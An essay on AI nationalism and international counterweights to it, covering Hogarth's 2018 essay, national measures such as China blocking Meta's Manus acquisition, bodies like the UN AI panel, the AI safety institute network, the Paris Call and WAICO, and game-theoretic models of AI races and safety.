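# International organisations and technologies as a counterweight to national AI agendas

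## AI nationalism and the call for a counterweight

AI nationalism is state policy that treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power and seeks to build, protect or withhold it for the nation's benefit. Such policy can include research grants and bans on selling start-ups to foreigners. A counterweight is an organisation or technology that moves AI development towards goals set by many countries and benefits shared among them.

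The ideas of AI nationalism and a counterweight to it owe much to *AI Nationalism*, a June 2018 essay by the British technology investor Ian Hogarth. He predicted that progress in machine learning would draw states into a race to control the technology, and closed by calling for organisations and technologies to act as a counterweight while the race lasted. The Next Web (2018) cited Hogarth that month in an article on America's lack of an AI policy, and the following spring the New Statesman (2019) discussed his prediction alongside the national AI strategies of Canada, France and India.

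An AI model is a program that acquires its abilities by training on data. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and whoever has the weights can run the model. Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Authors differ on how capable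 an AI must be to qualify, and Hogarth used the term without defining it.

### Why states would compete

Hogarth saw three ways in which machine learning could upset relations between states. Commercial uses would create vast new businesses and destroy millions of jobs, and the country that invested most effectively might end up the strongest economically. Military uses, from cyberattack to autonomous weapons, might give supremacy to whoever invested earliest and most aggressively. More general AI would also speed up science itself. He suspected that this effect would be the most profound, and gave the example of a state whose lead in AI let it build the first viable fusion reactor. He put each case at its extreme, but his argument holds even if the extremes don't come true, because a government that sees even a modest chance of falling permanently behind has a reason to act before it knows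 whether the chance is real.

He cited oil and nuclear technology as precedents, where governments became the main actors fairly soon and have remained so. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had no staff in 1941 and more than 100,000 people within three years. He thought public spending on AI in 2018 was tiny by comparison. Britain planned to spend roughly £500 million over several years, against an annual defence budget of £45 billion, while McKinsey estimated that the largest technology companies had spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016 alone. He thought that if states made a serious effort, investment could rise ten- to a hundredfold and AGI would arrive sooner.

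Countries would enter this race from very unequal positions. Hogarth counted seven companies that took most of the commercial gains from machine learning, all of them American or Chinese, with other countries as their customers. He quoted Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, who expected countries that could not tax the big AI firms to become economically dependent on the United States or China. Lee thought they would accept welfare subsidies in return for letting the firms keep profiting from their citizens.

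Hogarth was more hopeful. He thought Germany, Singapore, Canada or the UK could in theory compete head to head, because a government could match the leading firms' compute bills of hundreds of millions of dollars, and because perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of research, a good number of them in Britain and Canada. His optimism has not held up well, at least for his own country. In October 2026 Britain's Council for Science and Technology urged the government to draw up an AI sovereignty plan and warned that the country otherwise risked becoming a high-value AI customer (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

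Hogarth also acknowledged an objection to his thesis, which is that talent and capital cross borders. Between 2016 and 2017, Chinese-backed equity deals in American start-ups rose from 19 to 31, and American-backed deals in Chinese start-ups rose from 5 to 20. He judged that the economic and military stakes would override such ties. Both governments have since moved to restrict this kind of investment, which supports his judgment.

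### The nine measures, and which of them governments have taken

Hogarth listed nine actions a state could take, roughly in order of how often governments had taken them over the previous decade. He expected governments to use those at the bottom more often in the years that followed. Here is his list, with an example from 2025 or 2026 for each.

1. Fund research. Taken. The AI Security Institute, under the name it has carried since February 2025, reports £66 million a year in public funding and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public compute.
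2. Set standards and regulations that suit domestic concerns and companies. Taken, in a mild form. In June 2026 the British government launched a consortium on AI assurance, meaning the checking of AI systems for trustworthiness. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) lists growth of the UK economy among its aims.
3. Subsidise venture capital. Taken. In March 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency, announced a state guidance fund meant to draw nearly one trillion yuan into young technology firms, AI firms among them.
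4. Invest directly in key companies. Taken for chips, under discussion for AI developers. The US government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. In June 2026 President Trump said that it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI too, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).
5. Become a key customer of domestic champions. Taken. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the industry, noted in February 2025 a run of announcements that major AI companies were putting their frontier models to national security uses.
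6. Block foreign acquisitions. Taken. On 27 April 2026 the NDRC prohibited the purchase of the AI start-up Manus by the American company Meta, as Chan, Leung and Chan (2026), in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, reported.
7. Block foreign investment. Taken. The order on Manus, which Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, quoted, was itself a decision to "prohibit foreign investment in Manus". That month the NDRC also said that it would look much harder at foreign money in Chinese AI companies, American money above all.
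8. Block partnerships between domestic and foreign companies. Taken in part. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, records that Washington has tightened its rules on outbound investment and expanded its export controls on semiconductors. These rules restrict broad classes of dealings and stop short of a general ban on partnerships.
9. Nationalise key companies. Not taken. On 30 October 2026 Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, was still arguing for it.

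The Manus case fits the prediction most closely, because Hogarth had written that political leaders would ask whether to block acquisitions of AI start-ups "or perhaps even" reverse them. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It moved to Singapore in July 2025. Meta announced that it was buying the company that December and began building the technology into its chatbots. The NDRC opened a security review in January, citing possible data transfers and foreign ownership of services that operate in China, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. O'Melveny points out that the deal had closed by the time the NDRC ruled against it, so the parties had to take apart a company that Meta had already absorbed. Manus announced a return to independent operation in August, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after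 China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Having its headquarters in Singapore had not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to make an AI laboratory international by registering it in a small neutral country.

Hogarth's prediction deserves some credit, but governments were already blocking takeovers by 2018. His own chronology includes the American veto on a Chinese takeover of the German equipment maker Aixtron, and Trump's veto on the Qualcomm takeover in March 2018. Since then, governments have gone further, even undoing a finished deal. Hogarth wrongly expected no US antitrust action against Google or Amazon, because he thought Washington would care more about its strength against China. The US Justice Department sued Google in 2020 and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, so rivalry with China evidently does not determine all policy towards a domestic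 champion.

Support for public ownership of AI companies now comes from several directions. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5 per cent of their equity. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Republicans for warming to state shareholdings after years of calling Democrats socialists. According to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders went further in August. They proposed that the United States consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove financially unviable in the market, and argued that state control would let AI develop as a public good. R Street Institute's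 *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects such calls as the latest round of a demand that accompanies every major technological revolution.

Schneier and Sanders use a phrase close to Hogarth's, but they envisage a single government as the owner. A public good owned by the United States could leave everyone outside the country in the position Lee feared.

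### The closing argument

*AI Nationalism* is mostly a forecast, and Hogarth was careful to say that predicting something is different from welcoming it. His own proposal takes up only the last few paragraphs.

He argued that AI should become a global public good, and that the best long-term structure for this is a non-profit, global organisation whose governance reflects the interests of all countries and people, "some kind of cross between Wikipedia, and The UN". He conceded that expecting a leap to that structure now would be naive, given the vested interests of states and companies and the weakness of international institutions. He therefore thought a nationalist phase would probably come first. During that phase, smaller countries should build up their own position, and the world should also invest in "organisations and technologies that can counterbalance this trend". He wanted something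 like the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, led by organisations such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

A global public good is usually defined as something that anyone in any country can use and that one person's use does not diminish for another. Hogarth's examples were GPS, the internet protocols HTTP and TCP/IP, and the English language. These differ in who controls them. Nobody can switch off English, but the US government owns and operates GPS, which the whole world uses. There is a similar divide within AI. Published research and downloadable weights fit the definition well, but a model that people reach through a company's servers fits it badly, because each query takes up compute that somebody has to pay for and the operator can refuse service. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025)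 applies the term more narrowly, to AI safety, and leaves aside whether AI as a whole could qualify.

For the interim, Hogarth drew on George Orwell's 1945 distinction between patriotism and nationalism. Orwell described patriotism as devotion to a place and a way of life, with no wish to force them on other people, and nationalism as "inseparable from the desire for power", with the nationalist seeking more power and prestige for the nation. By analogy, AI patriotism is a smaller country's defensive effort to keep its own AI capacity without seeking dominance. Hogarth thought it likely to do good in the short term because strengthening smaller countries would make the global public good more likely later.

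The distinction concerns motive, but the nine measures look the same whatever the motive. Hogarth's main example of patriotism was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought for £400 million in 2014. He asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale, and whether it could still reverse it. China's Manus order did to Meta what Hogarth had wondered about doing to Google, and Beijing could describe it as defence of a home-grown company just as sincerely as London could have described the rescue of DeepMind. Some writers on trade draw the line by effect instead, reserving "nationalism" for policies that hamper AI production or trade in other countries. Outsiders can apply that test, but it would also count a British veto on the DeepMind sale as at least partly nationalist.

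Hogarth promises in his summary to discuss how a nationalist period might give way to cooperation, but he says little about how this would happen beyond placing hope in smaller countries. He does not say who would pay for the counterbalancing organisations or what would protect them from the governments whose behaviour he predicts. His two candidates for leadership make this problem harder, since one already belonged to Google and the other, then a non-profit, operated from the United States.

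### The promised sequel and the government post

Hogarth ended by saying that he planned to write more about the counterweight soon, but no direct sequel seems to have followed. The closest is his April 2023 Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, in which he backed a plan to turn the leading AI companies into "a Cern-like organisation", a reference to the European physics laboratory.

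Two months later he went into government. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he became chair of the UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce on 12 June 2023 and stayed on as it turned into the AI Safety Institute and then, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute. He sold his shares in three AI companies within the taskforce's scope, Anthropic among them, at a price fixed as of his appointment, so that he gained nothing from their later rise. The register lists his term as running to 9 December 2025, and an undated page of the institute's website also names him as chair. (The AI Taskforce in Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), which Lord Vallance chairs, is a different body.)

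The person who called for an international counterweight went on to lead a one-off national research organisation, funded by Britain and housed in a British ministry. Its renaming as the AI Security Institute in 2025 brought it closer to the security state. SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* describes a focus on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and AI Now read the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. But the institute briefs allied governments as well as its own, and it publishes many of its tools for testing models, including Inspect, as open-source software that researchers in any country can use and build on.

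## What makes an AI organisation international

Britain's AI Security Institute shares its testing tools with the world but answers to British ministers, taxpayers and law. Most bodies that work on AI similarly combine national and international features, which a single label of "national" or "international" hides. Four questions help identify these features.

1. **Who decides?** Someone sets the body's goals, appoints its head and can overrule its staff. Voting rules give only part of the answer, because a member that supplies most of the money or expertise may get its way without a vote.
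2. **Who pays and owns?** Funders can withdraw and owners can sell. For a laboratory, the question covers the chips as well as the bank account.
3. **Who gets the results?** Results can be reports, test methods, training courses, access to a model or the model weights themselves. A body may publish its reports to the world and keep the weights for its members.
4. **Whose law can stop it?** A court or ministry can act against a body wherever that body has its registration, its staff or its data centres.

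Whether an organisation is a counterweight to national AI agendas depends on who makes its decisions and who gets its results. Its funding and legal basis determine how long that arrangement lasts once an owner or a government turns against it.

An organisation can be international in some respects but not others. Only Swiss citizens sit in the governing assembly of the International Committee of the Red Cross, but dozens of governments fund it and it helps people in war zones around the world. Unlike a diplomatic forum, the open-weight model Kimi K3 was designed by a single Chinese company, Moonshot, under Chinese law, but anyone can download it.

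### Kinds of body

A global body, such as the United Nations, is open to every state and has most of them as members. A bloc, such as NATO, includes only states that share a region, an alliance or an interest. A treaty organisation (or intergovernmental organisation) is defined by its legal form rather than its membership. States create it by treaty, and it has a legal personality separate from theirs and usually some immunity from national courts. The UN and NATO are both treaty organisations.

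A network of national agencies does not exist separately from its members' governments. Each agency remains part of its own government, which funds it, instructs it and can withdraw it from the network at any time.

A company with offices in many countries has the weakest claim to be international, because its shareholders own it and its home government has authority over it. According to Veronika Blablová in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from CEIAS, a Slovak institute on Asia, the United States briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. Foreign customers had no say in that decision. Similarly, Manus's headquarters in Singapore did not protect it from Beijing.

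What a body does matters as much as its form. Some only talk, some test models or set standards, and some build AI. A body that writes reports on AI risk can easily share them with everyone, because they cost almost nothing to copy. A body that builds frontier models has to ration compute, and it holds weights and chips that a government may want to seize. States have built expensive technology together before, including CERN's particle accelerators and Intelsat's satellites, but none of the AI bodies described below builds frontier models. They can change the rules under which national laboratories compete, but a country that wants a frontier model still has to get it from an American or Chinese company.

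### The UN panel and dialogue

The United Nations comes closest to involving the whole world in decisions about AI. In August 2025, following the UN's 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, the General Assembly set up two AI bodies by one resolution, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts from different regions and disciplines. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants it to give governments shared evidence in place of hype and fear, as UN India reported. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where all 193 member states have a seat.

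Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can bind anyone. In June 2026 the Panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic damage, either by acting on its own or through malicious misuse (UNRIC, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*), but it has no power to act on the warning. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and GDN Online reported that it was not meant to produce a treaty. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law, thinks these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding rules on AI.

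Guterres has since urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He was speaking on 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports him saying that states could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. A day later he told the Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives every country the same evidence, and that states should use both to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*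 (2026) also reports that he insisted companies must be held accountable.

A year is very short for this. The General Assembly could pass a resolution in that time, but its resolutions on such matters don't bind states. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification is slow. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Nearly two years later, according to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. Independent overseers would also need access to American and Chinese data centres, which the two governments would have to grant.

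Some participants in Bridgetown wanted something more tangible than oversight and proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI. This would be a step from discussion towards building infrastructure, but a basic level of computing power is far less than training the most advanced models requires.

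### The network of AI safety institutes

In late 2023, national governments began to set up institutes for testing advanced AI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in San Francisco in November 2024, linked them. Its ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which took the chair.

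The network tests AI models and compares the results. In a first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, partly to find out how much results depend on the way each team sets up a test. A government needs to know this before it can rely on a foreign institute's findings. The network is not based on a treaty, and each government pays for its own institute. Spending varies widely, and few members can match Britain's.

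In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name, and the United States had done the same that June, when its institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The founding members had aimed for a common understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them. Under the new name, the network emphasises measuring what models can do and leaves each country to decide how to respond to the results. The change seems to have begun with national governments and then spread to the network. A treaty organisation would normally have to amend its founding agreement to change its purpose, a slow process, whereas the network needed only an understanding among officials.

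### The Paris Call

In November 2026 a group of states and companies promised, in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, to make more use of such testing. The call came out of a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted on 9 November. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists these names along with four civil society groups, and describes the declaration as open to others.

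The list had changed by the next day, when the Dutch government posted Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This version lists nine states, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, and nine companies, without the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The wording also differs between copies. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping an agreement, among the matters that need immediate results. The same sentence in the Canadian text includes transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but not verification.

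The signatories agreed to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to create a shared public repository. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut the models down. They also promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much to the developer's judgment. Policymakers promised whistleblowers a confidential channel.

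So anyone in the world may benefit from the results, if the repository appears. On the other three questions, the Paris Call is hardly an organisation. It has no council or budget, and it refers to safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks enforcement power, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that it contains no shared limits on risk.

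The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft therefore made promises to foreign governments that their own government had not made. If the US government ordered one of these companies to keep an evaluation secret, the declaration would give the company no legal ground to refuse.

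### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of these new bodies with its own founding treaty. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

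*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's 37 members: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa are members, but the United States, India, Japan and all European Union countries are not. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population, but adding up the national figures gives about two-fifths, and China alone accounts for over 40 per cent of that total.

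WAICO's remit is civilian. According to Magliveras's article-by-article reading of the agreement, WAICO's functions include matching members that need AI with suppliers, helping members build their own skills, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging joint work on open-source AI. WAICO comes closer to distributing AI than the other bodies do, although Magliveras does not list a laboratory among its functions.

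Each member has a seat on the Council, which needs two-thirds of its members present for a quorum. The Council tries to decide by consensus, but if every effort fails, it can pass a decision with two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would then be enough. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) China has no veto under these rules, so a two-thirds majority could outvote it.

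The rules look odder when membership is small, since the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. With three members, two would form a quorum and could decide for all three if they agreed. Magliveras worries that WAICO might then amount to a bilateral arrangement. China ratified on 6 November 2026, according to the published decision of its legislature's Standing Committee. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described China as the first of 38 founding members to ratify, though SESEC's list has 37.

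WAICO's members will owe annual contributions on a scale that uses the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and takes account of their level of development. Other governments, companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO may also earn revenue from joint projects. The agreement gives no budget figure, so China's eventual share is unknown.

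**Who gets the results, and whose law applies.** WAICO's training and supplier matching are for members, and any state its Council admits can join. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, where Chinese law will govern its staff and records like those of any other office unless its treaty status gives them immunity.

### Inclusion or influence

Supporters see WAICO as a way to give countries left out of existing groups a say in AI governance. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that followed that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. The complaint about exclusion has substance, because only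 one of the 37 countries on SESEC's list, Kenya, helped to found the network of safety institutes, and none signed the Paris Call. Xi has also offered developing countries AI training, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system that uses AI, which they could use whatever his motives are.

Critics see international AI organisations as another way for states to exert national influence. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a shift in Beijing's diplomacy from infrastructure and technical standards to remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, explains how an institution could change norms without passing any binding rule. It trains officials, convenes governments and coordinates research, and over the years its ways of working become accepted practice, which its members then promote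 in more powerful forums. He fears that state control of information will spread this way. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute in Washington goes further and warns of a "tech trap", similar to the debt trap that critics see in China's infrastructure loans.

China can also spread its influence through technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links the organisation to models such as Kimi K3, which perform near the frontier, cost much less to run than the leading American models and have downloadable weights. Blablová expects norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through WAICO's documents. She thinks WAICO so far mostly groups together things China already does country by country, and that Beijing's main gains may be more partners, steady support for its positions at the UN and openings for Chinese AI. She adds that WAICO could make users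 around the world safer if it encouraged stricter safety testing of Chinese models, which some studies have found easier to trick into misbehaviour than comparable Western ones.

These readings are compatible. A ministry in Zambia may get training that nobody else offered, and China may gain a customer and a friendly vote from the same course. Cronin's word "trap" implies that members could not leave, but there is little evidence for this. A member can withdraw from WAICO with a year's notice, and a country that runs downloaded weights on its own computers depends less on the supplier than one that rents access to a closed model. Dependence on Chinese chips, data centres and engineers would be harder to escape. A fair test of WAICO will be whether the Council ever adopts something that China opposes, and whether the matching service sends members to a Brazilian or French supplier when that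 supplier is better.

American-led bodies do no better on some of the same questions. At the World Bank, votes follow shareholdings. The United States holds about 16 per cent, enough to block changes to the founding articles, and by custom an American runs the bank from Washington. WAICO's written rules are more equal, but it has no record comparable to the bank's decades of lending, which let outsiders judge how the bank's rules work in practice.

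The United States launched and first chaired the network of AI safety institutes, whose members joined by invitation. They include rich countries with capable institutes of their own, so the work could continue if the United States lost interest. Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply chain for chips and AI that the US State Department started in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Britain and other partners, is more plainly a bloc. It exists to make its members less dependent on rivals, and countries outside it have no claim on what it achieves. Pax Silica and WAICO would both fail a test that excluded bodies led by a great power, but WAICO would more easily pass one that required a body to admit any country that applies. Semafor reported that Chinese officials were courting ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere while the United States pulled back from many global regulatory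 bodies. Those ministers may care less about how the two bodies compare than about which country engages with them.

### One central body or many

A government that wants a say in AI can now attend the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and several smaller groups. Some people see this mix of forums as a step towards a single authority, while others want to keep it.

The main arguments for and against centralisation appeared before most of these bodies existed. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. They argued that a central body would carry more political weight and spare governments the cost of sending delegations to many meetings, whereas having many bodies lets a state choose the one whose rules suit it. But a central body would be slow to set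 up and hard to change. It would also have to choose between depth and breadth, since strict rules deter states from joining and rules mild enough for everyone achieve little. They concluded that locking in a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation.

Kenya shows the benefits and drawbacks of taking part in several organisations. It has a seat at the UN, helped to found the safety institutes' network and signed the WAICO agreement. It can learn testing methods from one group and get training from another, and neither can assume Kenya will side with it. But Kenya has only a small number of specialists to divide among all three, whereas the United States or China could staff them easily.

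Magliveras argues that AI needs global regulation because private companies develop most of it, which makes national or regional rules insufficient. He thinks the UN should have provided that regulation. His premise is right, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion. The companies sell everywhere, yet the leading ones have their headquarters in two countries, and matching laws in those two would reach most frontier developers without any new organisation. The main difficulty is getting the two governments to agree, which a central body would also have to do.

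The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) takes the opposite view, favouring cooperation in particular domains, where practical success can come first, over a comprehensive agreement on broad principles. Countries can begin this kind of cooperation now. But the report, a policy paper from Cambridge's Bennett School, rests on 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, and official documents are better evidence of what organisations discuss than of what states will accept. Success in easy domains may also never carry over to the hard one, restraint by the leading powers.

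Which countries an organisation needs as members depends largely on the problem. For training officials or comparing test methods, each additional group of countries adds something, and overlap between groups wastes some money but does little other harm. A limit on dangerous systems needs the United States and China in the same arrangement, because one capable state outside the agreement can defeat it. Of the bodies described here, only the UN's include both countries, and the UN Dialogue cannot bind either.

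## Whether a counterweight would ease the race or add to it

Unlike today's international AI bodies, a joint laboratory would compete with the national champions for chips and researchers, and its staff might feel the same pressure to hurry. Showing that the race is dangerous is therefore not enough to justify a counterweight. The case for one rests on four premises.

1. Competition between states speeds up AI development and leads developers to cut safety.
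2. It also concentrates power in the state that wins.
3. An international effort would reduce the haste, the concentration of power, or both.
4. Such an effort is better started while states are still competing than afterwards.

### Whether rivalry costs safety

The first premise usually takes the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither competed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by the intensity of the rivalry. If safety work slows one state while the other keeps going, its security falls, so both cut safety to the minimum.

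That formula has no term for a catastrophe that hits both states. A government that feared losing control of its AI would have a selfish reason to slow down. It is also unclear whether both governments are racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that a race would be profoundly dangerous, but that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

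There is some experimental support for the premise. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. That risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers expected safer play at higher risk, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to take more risks than those ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and a setback hurt only the player who took the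 risk. Still, players seem to have responded more to each other than to the level of risk.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Any of them could slow down alone, so their wish for a common pace suggests they fear what the others would do. Critics, however, suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the incumbents.

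### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this worry into a model that most later work extends or criticises. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability, c, is random, with every value from 0 to a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each team chooses only its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' AI does no harm.

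A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. Its AI also becomes riskier by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(e × n), or complete safety if that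 number exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

### Adding a laboratory or replacing one

Two bitter rivals, with e = 1 and µ = 1, each win half the time if both choose complete safety, giving each an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team drops its safety to 0.9, it wins about 60 per cent of the time and its payoff rises to about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, so both cut safety until s = 0.5, where cutting further to 0.4 would lower a team's payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. At that point the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both had chosen complete safety.

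An international laboratory can be added to this model. The table also includes two cases that are not in the original paper but follow from the same rules. In both, one team commits to complete safety whatever the others do.

| Teams in the race | Safety chosen by each racer | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two racers | 0.50 | 50% |
| Three racers | 0.33 | 67% |
| Two racers and a fully safe third team | 0.48 | 50% |
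| One racer and one fully safe team | 0.82 | 12% |
| One merged team | 1.00 | 0% |

A third team raises the danger, which falls back to 50 per cent if two of the three merge. If there are only two teams and they merge, they have no rival and so no reason to accept any risk. Adding a third laboratory that never compromises on safety barely helps, because it wins only about 4 per cent of the time and the other two keep racing each other. But if one of the two original teams becomes fully safe, its rival can be more careful too, and the danger falls by about three-quarters. An international laboratory therefore helps most if it replaces a national one. A joint American and Chinese project would do that, whereas a laboratory founded by a group of smaller countries would leave both superpowers racing.

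Such a laboratory might still help by making the rivals less hostile. In this version of the model, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so going from two teams to three does not raise the danger if enmity falls by a third. If enmity falls by half, the chance of disaster with three teams is 33 per cent, down from 50 per cent at the start. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects. The model does not cover diplomacy, so it cannot show whether a new laboratory would make Washington and Beijing less hostile.

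### What the teams know about each other

The most surprising result in the original paper is that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. With µ and e still at 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent for two teams, up from 50 per cent when they know nothing, and 75 per cent for three, up from 67. These chances are the same if everyone knows everyone's capability, but the leader then considers only the team just behind it and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so closer races are more dangerous. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams are fully safe if they know nothing, but face a 56 per cent chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public.

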